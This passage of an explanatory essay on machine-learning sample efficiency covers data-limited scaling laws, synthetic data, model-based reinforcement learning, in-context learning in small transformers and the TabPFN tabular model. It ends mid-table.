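*L*₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. *T* is the total number of training examples, including repeats, and *D* is the number of distinct examples. The last term grows with the number of weights, so any fixed dataset has a best model size, and an infinitely large model would learn nothing useful from it. For 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 weights. Bryant and Liu compared their formula with five others on 18 tests of predicting beyond the fitted range, and theirs had the lowest typical error in 16.

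Their constants, like Hoffmann's, describe one way of training. So a saving of 8.5 is probably too high for ordinary training with very little data, and it doesn't limit what a different method could achieve.

Loss is also a poor measure of skill. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, although people are far better at most other tasks. No amount of reading would bring a person to a frontier model's loss. The formula can show how much text a network needs to predict text well, but it doesn't account for a learner who predicts text badly and reasons well. The claim that people are on a different curve is therefore a claim about skill, and nobody has fitted a comparable curve for skill.

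### Repeating text and averaging models

The simplest change is to use the same text more than once. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, up to four passes through a text lower the loss almost as much as the same amount of training on new text. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues published a scaling law for repeated data in which further passes help less and less but never do harm. Kim and colleagues found that further passes eventually do harm, and they note that Muennighoff's team removed most of the overfitting runs before fitting its law.

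Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. The question has practical importance because web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold. They used 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate for a person's first 18 years. With ordinary settings, too many passes over the text made the loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

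The remedy was an old one, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so makes it harder for the network to memorise. The best amount for the largest models was about 30 times the usual setting. With that change, loss fell steadily with size, closely following

*L* = 0.05/*N*^1.02 + 3.43

where *N* is in billions of weights. The overfitting that Bryant and Liu built into their formula had disappeared, at least up to the largest size that Kim and colleagues tried. But the constant at the end means that no single model trained this way would get below 3.43, however large it was.

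Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better. Each model starts from different random weights and is trained on the text in a different order. Averaging plausibly helps because each model learns different patterns. The table gives each recipe's data efficiency, meaning how many times as much text the standard recipe would need to perform as well.

| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Data efficiency |
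|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, one model with 1.4 billion weights | just above 3.43 | 2.09 |
| The same, unlimited size (extrapolated) | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Average of five models with 1.4 billion weights each | not stated | 3.75 |
| Unlimited number and size of models (extrapolated) | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The measured figure of 3.75 is safer than 5.17, which depends on curves fitted to the end points of other curves. Five models of that size together have 7 billion weights, 700 times as many as Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per weight recommends for so little text. In the break-even calculation, the data part of *C* shrinks by a factor of about four while the computation part grows enormously. Kim and colleagues estimate that unlimited text would lower the loss to between 1.89 and 1.96, so even their best extrapolated result closes just under a third of the gap between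 the standard recipe and that limit.

The final model does not have to be large. Kim and colleagues had eight small models write text, then trained a single model of 300 million weights on that text and the original text. This model kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. The researchers also found that the advantage held at up to 1.6 billion tokens, and they expect it to continue beyond that.

Their most striking result is a 17.5-fold saving in data when further training a model on mathematics. They trained eight copies of Llama 3.2, which was already pretrained, repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Averaged together, the copies scored 40.6% across three tests, compared with 39.2% for one copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens. This comparison somewhat overstates the new recipe's advantage, because the copy with more data used the original developers' settings. Better settings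 alone had raised a single model's score on the smaller dataset from 30.6% to 35.8%.

Contests have also encouraged work on training with limited data. BabyLM has entrants train language models on at most about 100 million words. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, entries that arranged the text like a school curriculum gained little. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* describes another effort, NanoGPT Slowrun, as relying on larger models, many passes over the data and strong measures against overfitting, much as Kim and colleagues did.

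### Text and patterns that machines generate

When text runs out, a model can also train on text written by another model. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) later tested this in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, again starting from 200 million tokens. They had Llama 3.1 rewrite each of 164,000 web documents 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia article, which produced about 18 times as much text as the originals. A model with 300 million weights trained on the originals and rewrites together reached a loss of 3.41 on ordinary web text, compared with 3.55 without the rewrites, a data efficiency of 1.48.

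Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised this to 1.64. The best method reached 1.80 by cutting each document into pieces and inserting between them explanations of how each piece follows from the text before it.

However, Llama, a heavily trained model, wrote the text. Kim and colleagues argue that their gains are not simply Llama's knowledge passing into the small model, and hope that a model could eventually write such text from its own data. Until someone shows this with a model trained from scratch, the result is little evidence on whether AI systems can do without heavy training.

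Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining avoids most of this problem. The generator learns from the same text as the final model, in three steps.

1. A search program finds pairs of related documents in the training text.
2. A network learns to write the second document of a pair when it receives the first. The same first document can appear with several different partners, which, as *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains, encourages varied output.
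3. The network receives documents drawn at random from the training text and writes new ones, and the final model trains on the old and new documents together.

Ordinary pretraining teaches a network how tokens within one document depend on each other. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining also teaches a network to take one document and write another that expresses the same idea, which it can do only by working out what the first is about. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, tested the method on a model with 3 billion weights and up to a trillion training tokens. It beat a model that repeated the original text instead. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that the method recovered up to about 60% of the advantage at answering questions that a third model gained from access to 20 times as much distinct text. This is probably equivalent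 to having much less than 12 times as much text, because the first additional text usually helps most. The method also used a separate, previously trained network to judge which documents were similar.

Machine-made data doesn't have to be language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used moving patterns on a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a rule sets each cell's next state based on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The rule is a tiny neural network with random weights, and every sequence of grids gets a new one. To predict the next grid, a model therefore has to infer the current rule from the grids in its context and apply it.

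Lee and colleagues trained language models on 164 million tokens of these patterns, then on ordinary text. The largest model had 3 billion weights and trained on 98 billion tokens of web pages. It needed nearly 37 billion fewer tokens of text to reach the final loss of a model trained without the patterns, a 1.6-fold speedup. In smaller models, a first stage of 164 million pattern tokens worked better than one of 1.6 billion tokens of good web text. Gains on reasoning tests varied. The score rose only from 36.6% to 37.9% on school mathematics problems with 32 attempts allowed, but from 25.9% to 36.5% on a mixed set of reasoning tasks with four attempts allowed.

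Unlike most of the other methods, this one saves both text and computation. It also comes closest to the hypothesis, because practice at inferring rules made later learning faster. Lee and colleagues traced most of the benefit to the attention layers, the parts of the network that let each token draw on earlier ones. The later learning still took tens of billions of tokens. The experiment therefore shows that one slow training process can speed up another, but it provides little evidence about learning a new task from a handful of examples.

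### Imagined experience

When a system learns by acting, interaction with the real environment is often limited. Model-based reinforcement learning reduces the need for this interaction by letting the system practise using its own predictions of what its actions will do.

EfficientZero V2, a successor to the Atari agent, considers a small sample of possible actions before each move, predicts where each would lead, and spends most of its simulated steps on the promising ones. It also returns to stored play and uses its current network to work out what the better moves would have been, so it can keep learning from old experience. After two hours of real play per game, it averages 2.43 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human tester scores 1. The figures in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* show that scores vary widely between games. The agent beats the human on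 15 of 26 games, with about 62,000 points to 8,500 on Asterix, but scores 100 to the human's roughly 70,000 on Private Eye. It tends to fail where rewards are rare and a player has to explore a large space to find them.

Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft without playing it. One network learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play to predict how the picture changes after each mouse movement or key press. A second network then practised inside this learned simulator, with rewards based on events marked in the recordings. Obtaining diamonds takes thousands of actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it from recordings alone. It did better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. Even when only 100 hours of the recordings included the mouse and keyboard actions, the simulator learned most of what it could learn when all the recordings included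 them.

Dreamer 4 needed no trial and error in the real game, but it was trained on recordings of people who had already learned to play through their own trial and error. These recordings gave it examples of useful behaviour that it would otherwise have had to discover.

Byrnes, who insists on counting AlphaZero's games even if most of them were imaginary, has another objection to comparing such agents with people. Someone who plays chess in their head or goes over yesterday's conversation pays little attention to what they see and hear. Replay therefore takes the place of new experience, and the hours of a lifetime limit the total of both. An agent can imagine dozens of games while the real one is paused. When a reader asked whether people might unconsciously run much faster simulations, Byrnes replied that he did not find this plausible. He applies the same objection to language models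 that read the same text four times. He considers all these techniques valuable to engineers who are short of data, but largely irrelevant to the question of how the brain learns so quickly.

This is a persuasive objection to the comparison with people. The agents are limited as evidence for the hypothesis mainly because, as with BBF, their designers built in the efficient learning method.

Language models have so far made little use of imagined experience. When a model practises programming, its developer can run the program, which usually takes less computation and is more accurate than having another network predict the result. A learned simulator would be more useful for work whose results are slow or expensive to observe, but nobody has built one general enough. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with about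 two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person. The enlarged model would need over a thousand times more memory than Tesla's current in-car computer.

### The catapulting proposal

All the savings so far are modest compared with the human advantage. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the writer Gwern, proposes closing the whole gap with a very different style of training. Nobody has tested the proposal, and Gwern rates it "unlikely".

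In an effect called grokking, a small network trained on an arithmetic problem soon memorises every training example but still gets nearly all new examples wrong. If training continues for much longer, the network sometimes begins to get new examples right, because it has replaced the memorised answers with a general procedure. Weight decay, which pushes the network's weights towards zero, makes this more likely because a general procedure can work with smaller weights than a long list of answers.

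Gwern suspects that ordinary training keeps large language models in something like the memorising stage. In his view, training leads to an easily reached solution made up of facts and shortcuts, and as new text keeps arriving, refining that solution always improves predictions more than searching for a better one. He thinks brains, with far more connections than their experience seems to require, forget most details and eventually reach general solutions. This would explain why people remember so little of what they read yet apply it so well.

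To reproduce the effect, he would train a network with more than 10 trillion weights, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words. Developers would choose varied text and remove anything repetitive. They would repeatedly make the training steps very large and then shrink them again. The large steps are meant to catapult the network out of its current solution, and the small ones to let it settle into a new one. The network's loss would jump each time the steps grew, and for much of the training it would look worse than an ordinary model.

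Training would take less computation than the model's size suggests. It takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training 100 trillion weights for one pass over 100 million tokens would need 6 × 10²² operations, the same as training a compute-optimal model with about 22 billion weights. However, the recipe would need many such passes, and they would have to run one after another.

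Kim and colleagues' results fit the proposal in one respect, because large models with strong weight decay learned more from a small amount of text. But the losses followed a smooth curve that levels off, with no sudden improvement, and the largest single model was thousands of times smaller than the one Gwern has in mind.

The proposal is also hard to refute, because it predicts poor results until late in training. Anyone whose experiment fails can say the model was too small, the steps were wrong or the run was too short. Gwern suggests smaller tests that would be easier to interpret. Researchers could train small models on arithmetic, score them only on the hardest 0.1% of problems, and check whether any schedule of large and small steps changes the exponent of the scaling law. The exponent matters because improving it would give an advantage that keeps growing with scale, rather than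 the one-time saving from a better constant. Researchers could then examine the best network's weights to see whether it carries out addition or has only memorised more sums.

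## Small transformers trained on many invented problems

Researchers can more easily tell whether a network has learned a procedure or stored its answers when they invent the problems themselves, because they can then work out the best possible answer to each one. Lee and colleagues' moving patterns, with a new rule for every sequence, were problems of this kind. Since 2022, several groups have used simpler invented problems to study small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They define a family of problems, train a network from random weights on some of them, and test it on others. The problems have little practical use, but researchers can change one feature of the training at a time and see whether the network still becomes a learner.

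### What related tasks have in common

The theory is older than transformers. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, studied a learner that draws tasks from a single source of related tasks and looks for assumptions that suit all of them. His shorter paper *Learning Model Bias*, which dates from the 1990s, shows that a learner tackling *n* suitable tasks together needs a number of examples per task of at most the order of

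*a* + *b*/*n*

Here *a* is what a task requires once the learner has the right assumptions, and *b* is what it takes to find those assumptions, which is shared by all the tasks.

*Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) analyses the simplest case. Suppose each input is a list of 1,000 numbers, and each task is to find the 1,000 coefficients that turn the list into an answer. A learner with no other information needs 1,000 exact examples, one for each unknown. Now suppose the answer in every task depends only on the same ten combinations of the numbers. Once these combinations are known, only ten unknowns remain, so ten examples are enough.

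Finding the combinations also takes data. Specifying ten directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions takes 10 × (1,000 − 10) = 9,900 numbers, and each task adds ten more. With *n* tasks, the count per task is 10 + 9,900/*n*, which has Baxter's form. With ten tasks the count is still 1,000, so there is no saving. It falls to 109 with a hundred tasks and to about 20 with a thousand. The break-even formula *n* = *C*/(*s* − *c*) gives the same threshold, 9,900/(1,000 − 10) = 10 tasks. Noisy examples would raise all these figures.

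The saving depends on the tasks having something in common and on the learner looking for it. In this example, an engineer has told the learner to look for shared combinations. Experiments can test whether an ordinary network finds shared structure without such help.

### Learning a linear function from a prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on linear functions of 20 inputs.

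1. A program draws 20 random coefficients. These define a function that multiplies each input by its coefficient and adds up the results.
2. The program draws a series of random inputs, each a list of 20 numbers, and calculates the function's value for each.
3. The transformer receives the first input and predicts the value. It then receives the correct value and the second input, and so on through the series.
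4. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error of all these predictions.
5. The program discards the function and draws another.

Garg and colleagues trained the network for 500,000 steps with 64 functions each, then fixed its weights and tested it on new functions. They compared it with least squares, the standard method of choosing the coefficients that best fit the examples. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, least squares reaches an error of 0 after 20 examples, when it has as many equations as unknowns. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It also did about as well as least squares with fewer than 20 examples.

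Memorizing the training functions can't explain this result. The network was trained on 32 million functions, but answering with the closest of them would have given an error of about 0.2, over 300 times higher than its actual error. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 different functions. Answering with the closest of those would have given an error of about 0.5, yet this network did nearly as well as the first.

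The same method worked for more complicated families. When only three of the 20 inputs mattered, the transformer used that fact to beat least squares. It also learned unseen decision trees from 100 examples. These trees reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. Standard tree-fitting programs did much worse with the same examples, but the transformer had practised on random trees of exactly this type, which gave it a prior that the other programs lacked.

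These results fit the adaptation claim on a very small scale. They also show how much training a network can need before it learns new problems efficiently. If each prompt held about 40 examples, the network was trained on about 1.3 billion examples to do what least squares does with no training. An engineer would accept that much training only for a family of problems with no good known method, and only if there were many new problems to solve.

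### Gradient descent inside the network

The weights are fixed during the test, so the learning must happen in the network's ordinary computation from input to output. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that this computation is a form of gradient descent, and showed how a single attention layer could perform one step of it.

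An attention layer updates each token by comparing it with others. It computes a score for how well two tokens match, multiplies the score by some of the other token's content, and adds up the results. A standard layer first converts the scores into shares that sum to one, but von Oswald and colleagues left out this conversion. They put each example's input *xᵢ* and value *yᵢ* into one token. Suppose that the score is *xᵢ* · *x*, which means multiplying the example's input by the new input entry by entry and adding up, and that the content is *yᵢ*. For a new input *x*, the layer then produces a multiple of

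Σ *yᵢ* (*xᵢ* · *x*)

Now take a linear function whose coefficients are all zero and improve it with one step of gradient descent on *N* examples. If *η* is the step size, the coefficients become (*η*/*N*) Σ *yᵢ* *xᵢ*, so the prediction for *x* is

(*η*/*N*) Σ *yᵢ* (*xᵢ* · *x*)

This is the same sum, and the layer's weights can supply the factor in front.

For instance, suppose the function is *y* = 2*x* and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4). With a step size of 0.4, gradient descent moves the coefficient from 0 to 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. The attention layer reaches the same prediction without computing a coefficient. It adds 2 × (1 × 3) and 4 × (2 × 3) to get 30, then multiplies by 0.2. One step is enough only because the step size happens to suit these examples.

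Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether a network that could work this way would learn to do so. They trained a single simplified layer on functions of ten inputs, with ten examples of each function. It had the same error as one gradient step with a well-chosen step size, and its predictions were almost identical. Weights halfway between the trained and hand-built ones worked equally well. Stacks of several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for directions in which the error changes unusually fast or slowly.

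This is strong evidence for the simplest networks, though a single layer without the usual conversion can do little else with such inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only a limited part of what full transformers do.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports a different mechanism in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains, sequences in which the chance of each next symbol depends only on the current one. Gibson and colleagues interrupted the connections between parts of the network one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. In networks that could handle new chains, the first layer added to each symbol a record of the one before it. The second layer found earlier occurrences of the current symbol and read off what had followed them. The network was in effect counting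 how often one symbol followed another, which is a good way to learn a Markov chain and has little to do with gradient descent.

Training can therefore produce a learning procedure that researchers can locate inside the network. The procedure depends on the training problems, so gradient descent is probably one of several such procedures.

### How many problems a network needs

A transformer can't memorise its problems if every prompt contains a new one, but most real training data repeat a limited number of tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested how many different tasks a transformer must train on before it can solve new ones. The researchers took every training problem from a fixed pool of linear functions of eight inputs and gave up to 16 slightly noisy examples per prompt.

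When the training functions come from a fixed pool, the best strategy in training is to memorise the pool. The ideal memoriser averages the stored functions' predictions, weighting each function by e^(−2*S*), where *S* is its total squared error on the examples in the prompt. A function whose *S* is higher by 1 gets only about 14% as much weight, so a few examples are usually enough to identify the right one. If the function is new, this method can only blend old ones. The best method for new functions is ridge regression, a variant of least squares that shrinks the coefficients a little to allow for noise, but it does slightly worse on the training pool. A network that minimised its training error would therefore lose the ability to learn new functions.

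With up to about 64 functions in the pool, the transformers behaved like the ideal memoriser and did poorly on new functions. They did better on new functions with larger pools. When the pool was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, training on more prompts from the same pool eventually moved the network towards memorising. Above that threshold, the extra training moved it closer to ridge regression, even though each function had already appeared thousands of times.

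The threshold was low compared with the variety of possible problems. It roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, whereas the number of functions needed to cover the possibilities grows exponentially. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 functions, presumably because it had less room to store them. Weight decay also lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate.

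Kirsch and colleagues had already reported a move from memorising to general learning on a toy classification problem in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022). Raventós and colleagues added a comparison between the network and the best possible memoriser, and found that general learning appeared well before the pool was large enough for memorising to work on new functions.

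The finding is encouraging for the hypothesis because training on a limited number of tasks can produce a network that learns tasks from a much larger family. But when the number of tasks is below the threshold, training longer on the same tasks makes the network a worse learner. Adding layers also raised the number of tasks required in the smaller networks that Raventós and colleagues tested.

Recent work has revised the idea that the number of tasks is what counts. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) analysed the same regression problem with kernel regression, an older method that can't develop new internal features as it learns. Kernel regression learns the simple parts of a solution before the complicated ones, which makes its progress predictable. Turnbull and Simon wrote the ideal memoriser as a sum of increasingly complicated terms.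 The simplest term depends only on the average function in the pool. Apart from a correction for that average, the next important term is the sum Σ *yᵢ* (*xᵢ* · *x*) from von Oswald's construction, and it is nearly the best method for new functions. Further terms capture peculiarities of the pool and pull predictions back towards the stored functions.

On this account, a general learner would become a memoriser with more training. A large pool helps because a larger random sample from a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, resembles the full distribution more closely, so it has fewer peculiarities to learn. A carefully chosen small pool should work just as well.

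Turnbull and Simon confirmed this with a pool of four functions of three inputs, balanced so that their average was zero and they spread equally in all directions. A network with fixed internal features began to learn new functions after about a million training prompts, and after a billion it still had not memorised the four. They also trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 functions of eight inputs, far below the threshold Raventós and colleagues had found. With an ordinary random pool, the network first learned new functions well and later memorised the pool. Reducing the pool's kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, to 30% of its usual value delayed the memorising. When they removed the kurtosis altogether, the network was still a general learner at the end of training.

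This is good evidence that the number of tasks was a proxy for how well the pool represented its family of tasks. It's less clear how far the result extends, because the theory covers only linear functions with Gaussian inputs. A designer can balance a pool only after describing the whole family mathematically, and nobody can describe the tasks in ordinary text that way.

### Why the ability can fade

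Singh and colleagues reported in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) that in-context learning can appear during training and later disappear. According to *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a model that can either use its context or memorise the answers uses its context first and gradually switches to memorising. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because the extra training removes the model's ability to learn quickly from context.

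Researchers first looked for the cause of this fading in particular circuits that compete inside the network. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found the same fading in networks that never formed the circuit in question. They explain it as a trade-off between the general solution, which is simpler, and the memorising solution, which has lower training loss.

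Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculated when the switch should happen. Their artificial documents consist of words drawn at random from a vocabulary of *K* words. Each document has one of *D* topics, and a topic is simply a list of how likely each word is. After seeing *t* words of a document on an unknown topic, the best estimate of the probability that the next word is *a* is

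(number of times *a* has appeared + 1) / (*t* + *K*)

This rule is the same for every topic, old or new. A specialist stores all *D* topics, identifies which one the text is about, and predicts from the stored list. The lists contain roughly *D* × *K* numbers, and Cagnetta and Christensen showed that even an ideal learner needs considerably more training words than that to specialise. The number of words it needs to learn the general rule doesn't depend on *D*.

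With a vocabulary of 64 words and documents of 128 words, the lists for 32 topics hold 2,048 numbers, as many as there are words in 16 documents, while those for 8,192 topics hold 524,288, or 4,096 documents' worth. A network therefore remains a general learner for longer when there are more topics. One-layer transformers closely followed these predictions, which Cagnetta and Christensen made without fitting any constants to the results. They conclude that fading is inevitable as training data from a fixed set of topics grow, unless something limits the network's size or its training.

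Gibson and colleagues' experiments with Markov chains suggest how a limit on a network's size works. Their network soon memorised the chains when there were few of them. Above a first threshold, it learned to handle new chains but later lost the ability. The time before this loss grew as the number of chains approached a second threshold, roughly as one over the square of the remaining distance. Raising the number from half of the second threshold to nine tenths of it would multiply the time by 25. Gibson and colleagues think that above the second threshold the network can't store the chains reliably and permanently remains a general learner.

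The earlier regression results are compatible with this. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network for 2 million steps, four times longer than usual. With small pools, the network approached ridge regression and then drifted away, and the drift began later as the pool grew. Above the threshold, it was still getting closer to ridge regression when training stopped. The network may have lacked the capacity to drift away, or training may have ended too early to show it. The difference matters for large models, because the drift would return with greater capacity if the first explanation is right, and with longer training alone if the second is.

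On familiar topics, though, the specialist is the more sample-efficient of the two. The number of words it needs to recognise a known topic grows only with the logarithm of the number of topics, here 8,192. Estimating an unfamiliar topic takes at least about as many words as there are in the vocabulary. Cagnetta and Christensen even object to calling the specialist a memoriser, because it has stored topics rather than documents and predicts new documents on those topics well. It is the better choice if every task will be familiar, but the adaptation claim concerns unfamiliar tasks.

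### Repetition, variety and people

Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning in their toy problem also required two properties of the training data. The data had to be bursty, with items turning up several times close together, and had to include many rare items. Both properties make the context useful, because a recent appearance of an item contains the answer and the network sees a rare item too seldom to memorise it.

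*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2025) compared transformers with 530 people. In each trial, the people saw seven images alternating with seven digits around a ring, with one of the images repeated in the centre. The right answer was always the digit three places clockwise from that image in the ring. Participants weren't told this rule, but they could work it out from feedback or memorise which digit went with each image.

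The researchers varied how evenly the images appeared, making an image's frequency proportional to 1/rank^*α*. At *α* = 0 all images were equally common, and at *α* = 4 a single image made up 92% of the trials. Participants reached about 86% accuracy in training, with no clear difference between the versions. They were then tested without feedback on unfamiliar images, which they could answer only with the rule, and on familiar images in an uninformative ring, which they could answer only from memory.

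| Test | Even frequencies (*α* = 0) | One dominant image (*α* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| People, rule | 85.7% | 17.0% |
| People, memory | 7.3% | 97.4% |
| Transformers, rule | about 100% | about 10% |
| Transformers, memory | chance | near 100% |

In both groups the change came at around *α* = 1. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found that individual networks trained at this value learned one strategy or the other. Averaging across networks had hidden this split in earlier studies, which described the value as a sweet spot where transformers learn both. When half the trials came from the even distribution and half from a skewed one with *α* = 2, 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people did learn both strategies, doing well on both tests.

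The order of the trials affected people and transformers differently. People who saw varied images first and repetitive ones later did better with the rule than people who saw them in the opposite order, and did no worse on memory. Transformers learned the rule during the varied half, then lost it during the repetitive half. In the opposite order, they lost what they had memorised.

This loss is relevant to the accumulation claim. The transformers could hold both skills when the two kinds of practice were mixed, so limited capacity doesn't explain the loss. Adjusting the weights for one skill overwrote the other. The comparison is again between experienced adults and networks that started from random weights, so it doesn't show that people have a better learning algorithm. The networks were also very small, with two layers in the main experiments.

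Two older types of network, one with internal memory and one without, mastered the training trials but never learned the rule. Transformers do seem to find strategies for learning in context more easily, but attention isn't essential for this kind of learning. Hochreiter and colleagues obtained it from a network with internal memory in 2001, and Turnbull and Simon obtained it from methods that can't develop their own features.

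### Problems outside the family

In nearly all the tests described so far, the new problem came from the same family as the training problems. Garg and colleagues also tried some mild departures from the training conditions, though the functions were still linear. Their transformer did reasonably well when the examples contained noise that was absent from training, or when the new input came from a different region than the examples. It also stayed accurate when the new input was up to twice as large as usual, and its accuracy declined slowly beyond that.

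Problems from a new family are a harder test. In 2023, Yadlowsky and colleagues reported that transformers trained on certain families of functions failed on functions outside them. The formulas for the learned procedures give good reason to expect this. Suppose a network has learned the counting rule for topics, with a vocabulary of two words, and it now receives a document in which the two words strictly alternate. After 100 words, the rule gives the first word a probability of (50 + 1)/(100 + 2), or exactly one half, and after 1,000 words the probability is still one half. Because the rule doesn't use word order, the network never improves, however long the document is, and this flat performance would count against the adaptation claim.

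Training on suitable problems can remove a particular blind spot. Gibson and colleagues' transformers also began by counting single symbols, but they were trained on sequences in which order mattered. When there were enough different chains, the networks abruptly switched to counting pairs. Counting pairs would not have helped if every sequence had been a random draw from a topic. The outer loop finds a procedure that works well on its training problems, and these experiments give no evidence that it finds a more general one.

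Designers can prevent memorising by generating a new problem for every prompt, as Garg and colleagues did. It is harder to make the family of problems broad enough to include the ones people want solved. TabPFN, a network that analyses tables of data, was an attempt to do this with invented tables. Language models instead get their variety from human writing, and Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide such text into tasks or measure how diverse those tasks are.

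## TabPFN: a network trained once to analyse new tables

Predicting a missing answer in a table is much the same problem that Garg and colleagues gave their transformer. Each of the other rows lists some inputs and an answer. For example, a hospital might use past patients' ages, test results and whether they came back within a month to predict whether a patient leaving today will come back. TabPFN, a transformer from the University of Freiburg and the company Prior Labs, is trained on millions of invented tables and then makes predictions for a real one without further training. One computationally intensive training run has replaced a great deal of repeated fitting on real tables. But people had to design the invented tables, and TabPFN does worse on real ones that don't resemble them.

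### A new model for every table

For about twenty years, the standard tool for this task was the boosted decision tree. A boosting program builds many small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Popular boosting programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost fit a new model to every table, using nothing learned from earlier tables. Analysts often tune the program too, which can take hours because they fit it many times with different settings and keep the settings that predict best on rows not used for fitting.

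Neural networks had trouble with tables, partly because the same number can be a temperature in one table and a price in another. Most tables are also small. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues note in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) that 76% of the datasets on a popular sharing site have fewer than 10,000 rows.

### Training on invented tables

TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network, a kind of model that Müller and colleagues introduced in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). The 2025 version is trained as follows.

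1. A program chooses a table size and draws a random causal graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow means that one point's value affects another's.
2. The program gives each arrow a random rule, such as a small neural network, a decision tree or a division into categories, and adds some noise.
3. For each row, it feeds random numbers into the points where the graph starts and calculates the values of all the others.
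4. It picks some points as input columns and one as the column to predict. The remaining points act as causes that nobody recorded.
5. It makes the table messier by deleting entries, distorting scales or rounding numbers.
6. The transformer receives the table with some answers hidden and predicts them. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and the program discards the table.

Hollmann and colleagues trained each network on about 130 million tables, most with far fewer input columns than the maximum of 160. Because every table was new, the network couldn't do well by memorising earlier ones, which is what Raventós and colleagues' transformers did when their pool of training problems was too small.

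Once the network is trained, a user gives it a whole real table, including the rows that need predictions, and it fills in the missing answers in a single pass. Each layer updates its representation of every cell, using first the other cells in the same row and then the cells in the same column. The network never uses the rows to be predicted when it processes the rows with known answers, so it can process the known rows once and reuse the result.

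### Why the predictions are approximately Bayesian

Bayesian prediction starts with a prior over possible explanations and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Here the explanations are the causal models that the program can draw. Let *θ* be one such model, *D* the rows with known answers and *x* the inputs of a new row. The probability of an answer *y* is

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*) *p*(*θ* | *D*) d*θ*

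This is the average of all the models' predictions, each weighted by how probable the model is given *D*.

In an invented example with only two models, the program draws model A 80% of the time and model B 20%. For a new row, A gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.2. If the known rows are four times as likely under B as under A, the two models end up equally probable, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. The prediction is then the average of 0.9 and 0.2, which is 0.55.

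With an enormous number of possible causal graphs, nobody can work through the sum. TabPFN gets close to the answer because of how training scores its predictions. Imagine all the tables that the program could produce with the same visible entries, and suppose that the hidden answer is "yes" in a share *p* of them. A network that gives "yes" a probability of *q* has an average loss of

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

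which is lowest when *q* = *p*. That share is also the Bayesian probability, because the program draws tables according to the prior. In practice the network almost never meets the same visible entries twice and has to generalise from similar tables, so the match is approximate.

The best methods for Raventós's linear functions and for Cagnetta and Christensen's topics are also Bayesian predictions, with priors simple enough to yield a formula. A prior-data fitted network needs only a program that can draw examples from the prior, not a formula. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes this as moving the computation for learning from each new dataset to a single pretraining phase, which is called amortisation.

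### Seconds against hours

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 input columns. The task was to predict a category in 29 of them and a number in the other 28. Each method learned from 90% of the rows and predicted the rest, over ten different splits. They compared TabPFN with methods that included the three boosting programs and an ordinary neural network trained from scratch on each table, with up to four hours of tuning on eight processor cores. On each dataset, the best method scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

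| Method | Categories | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
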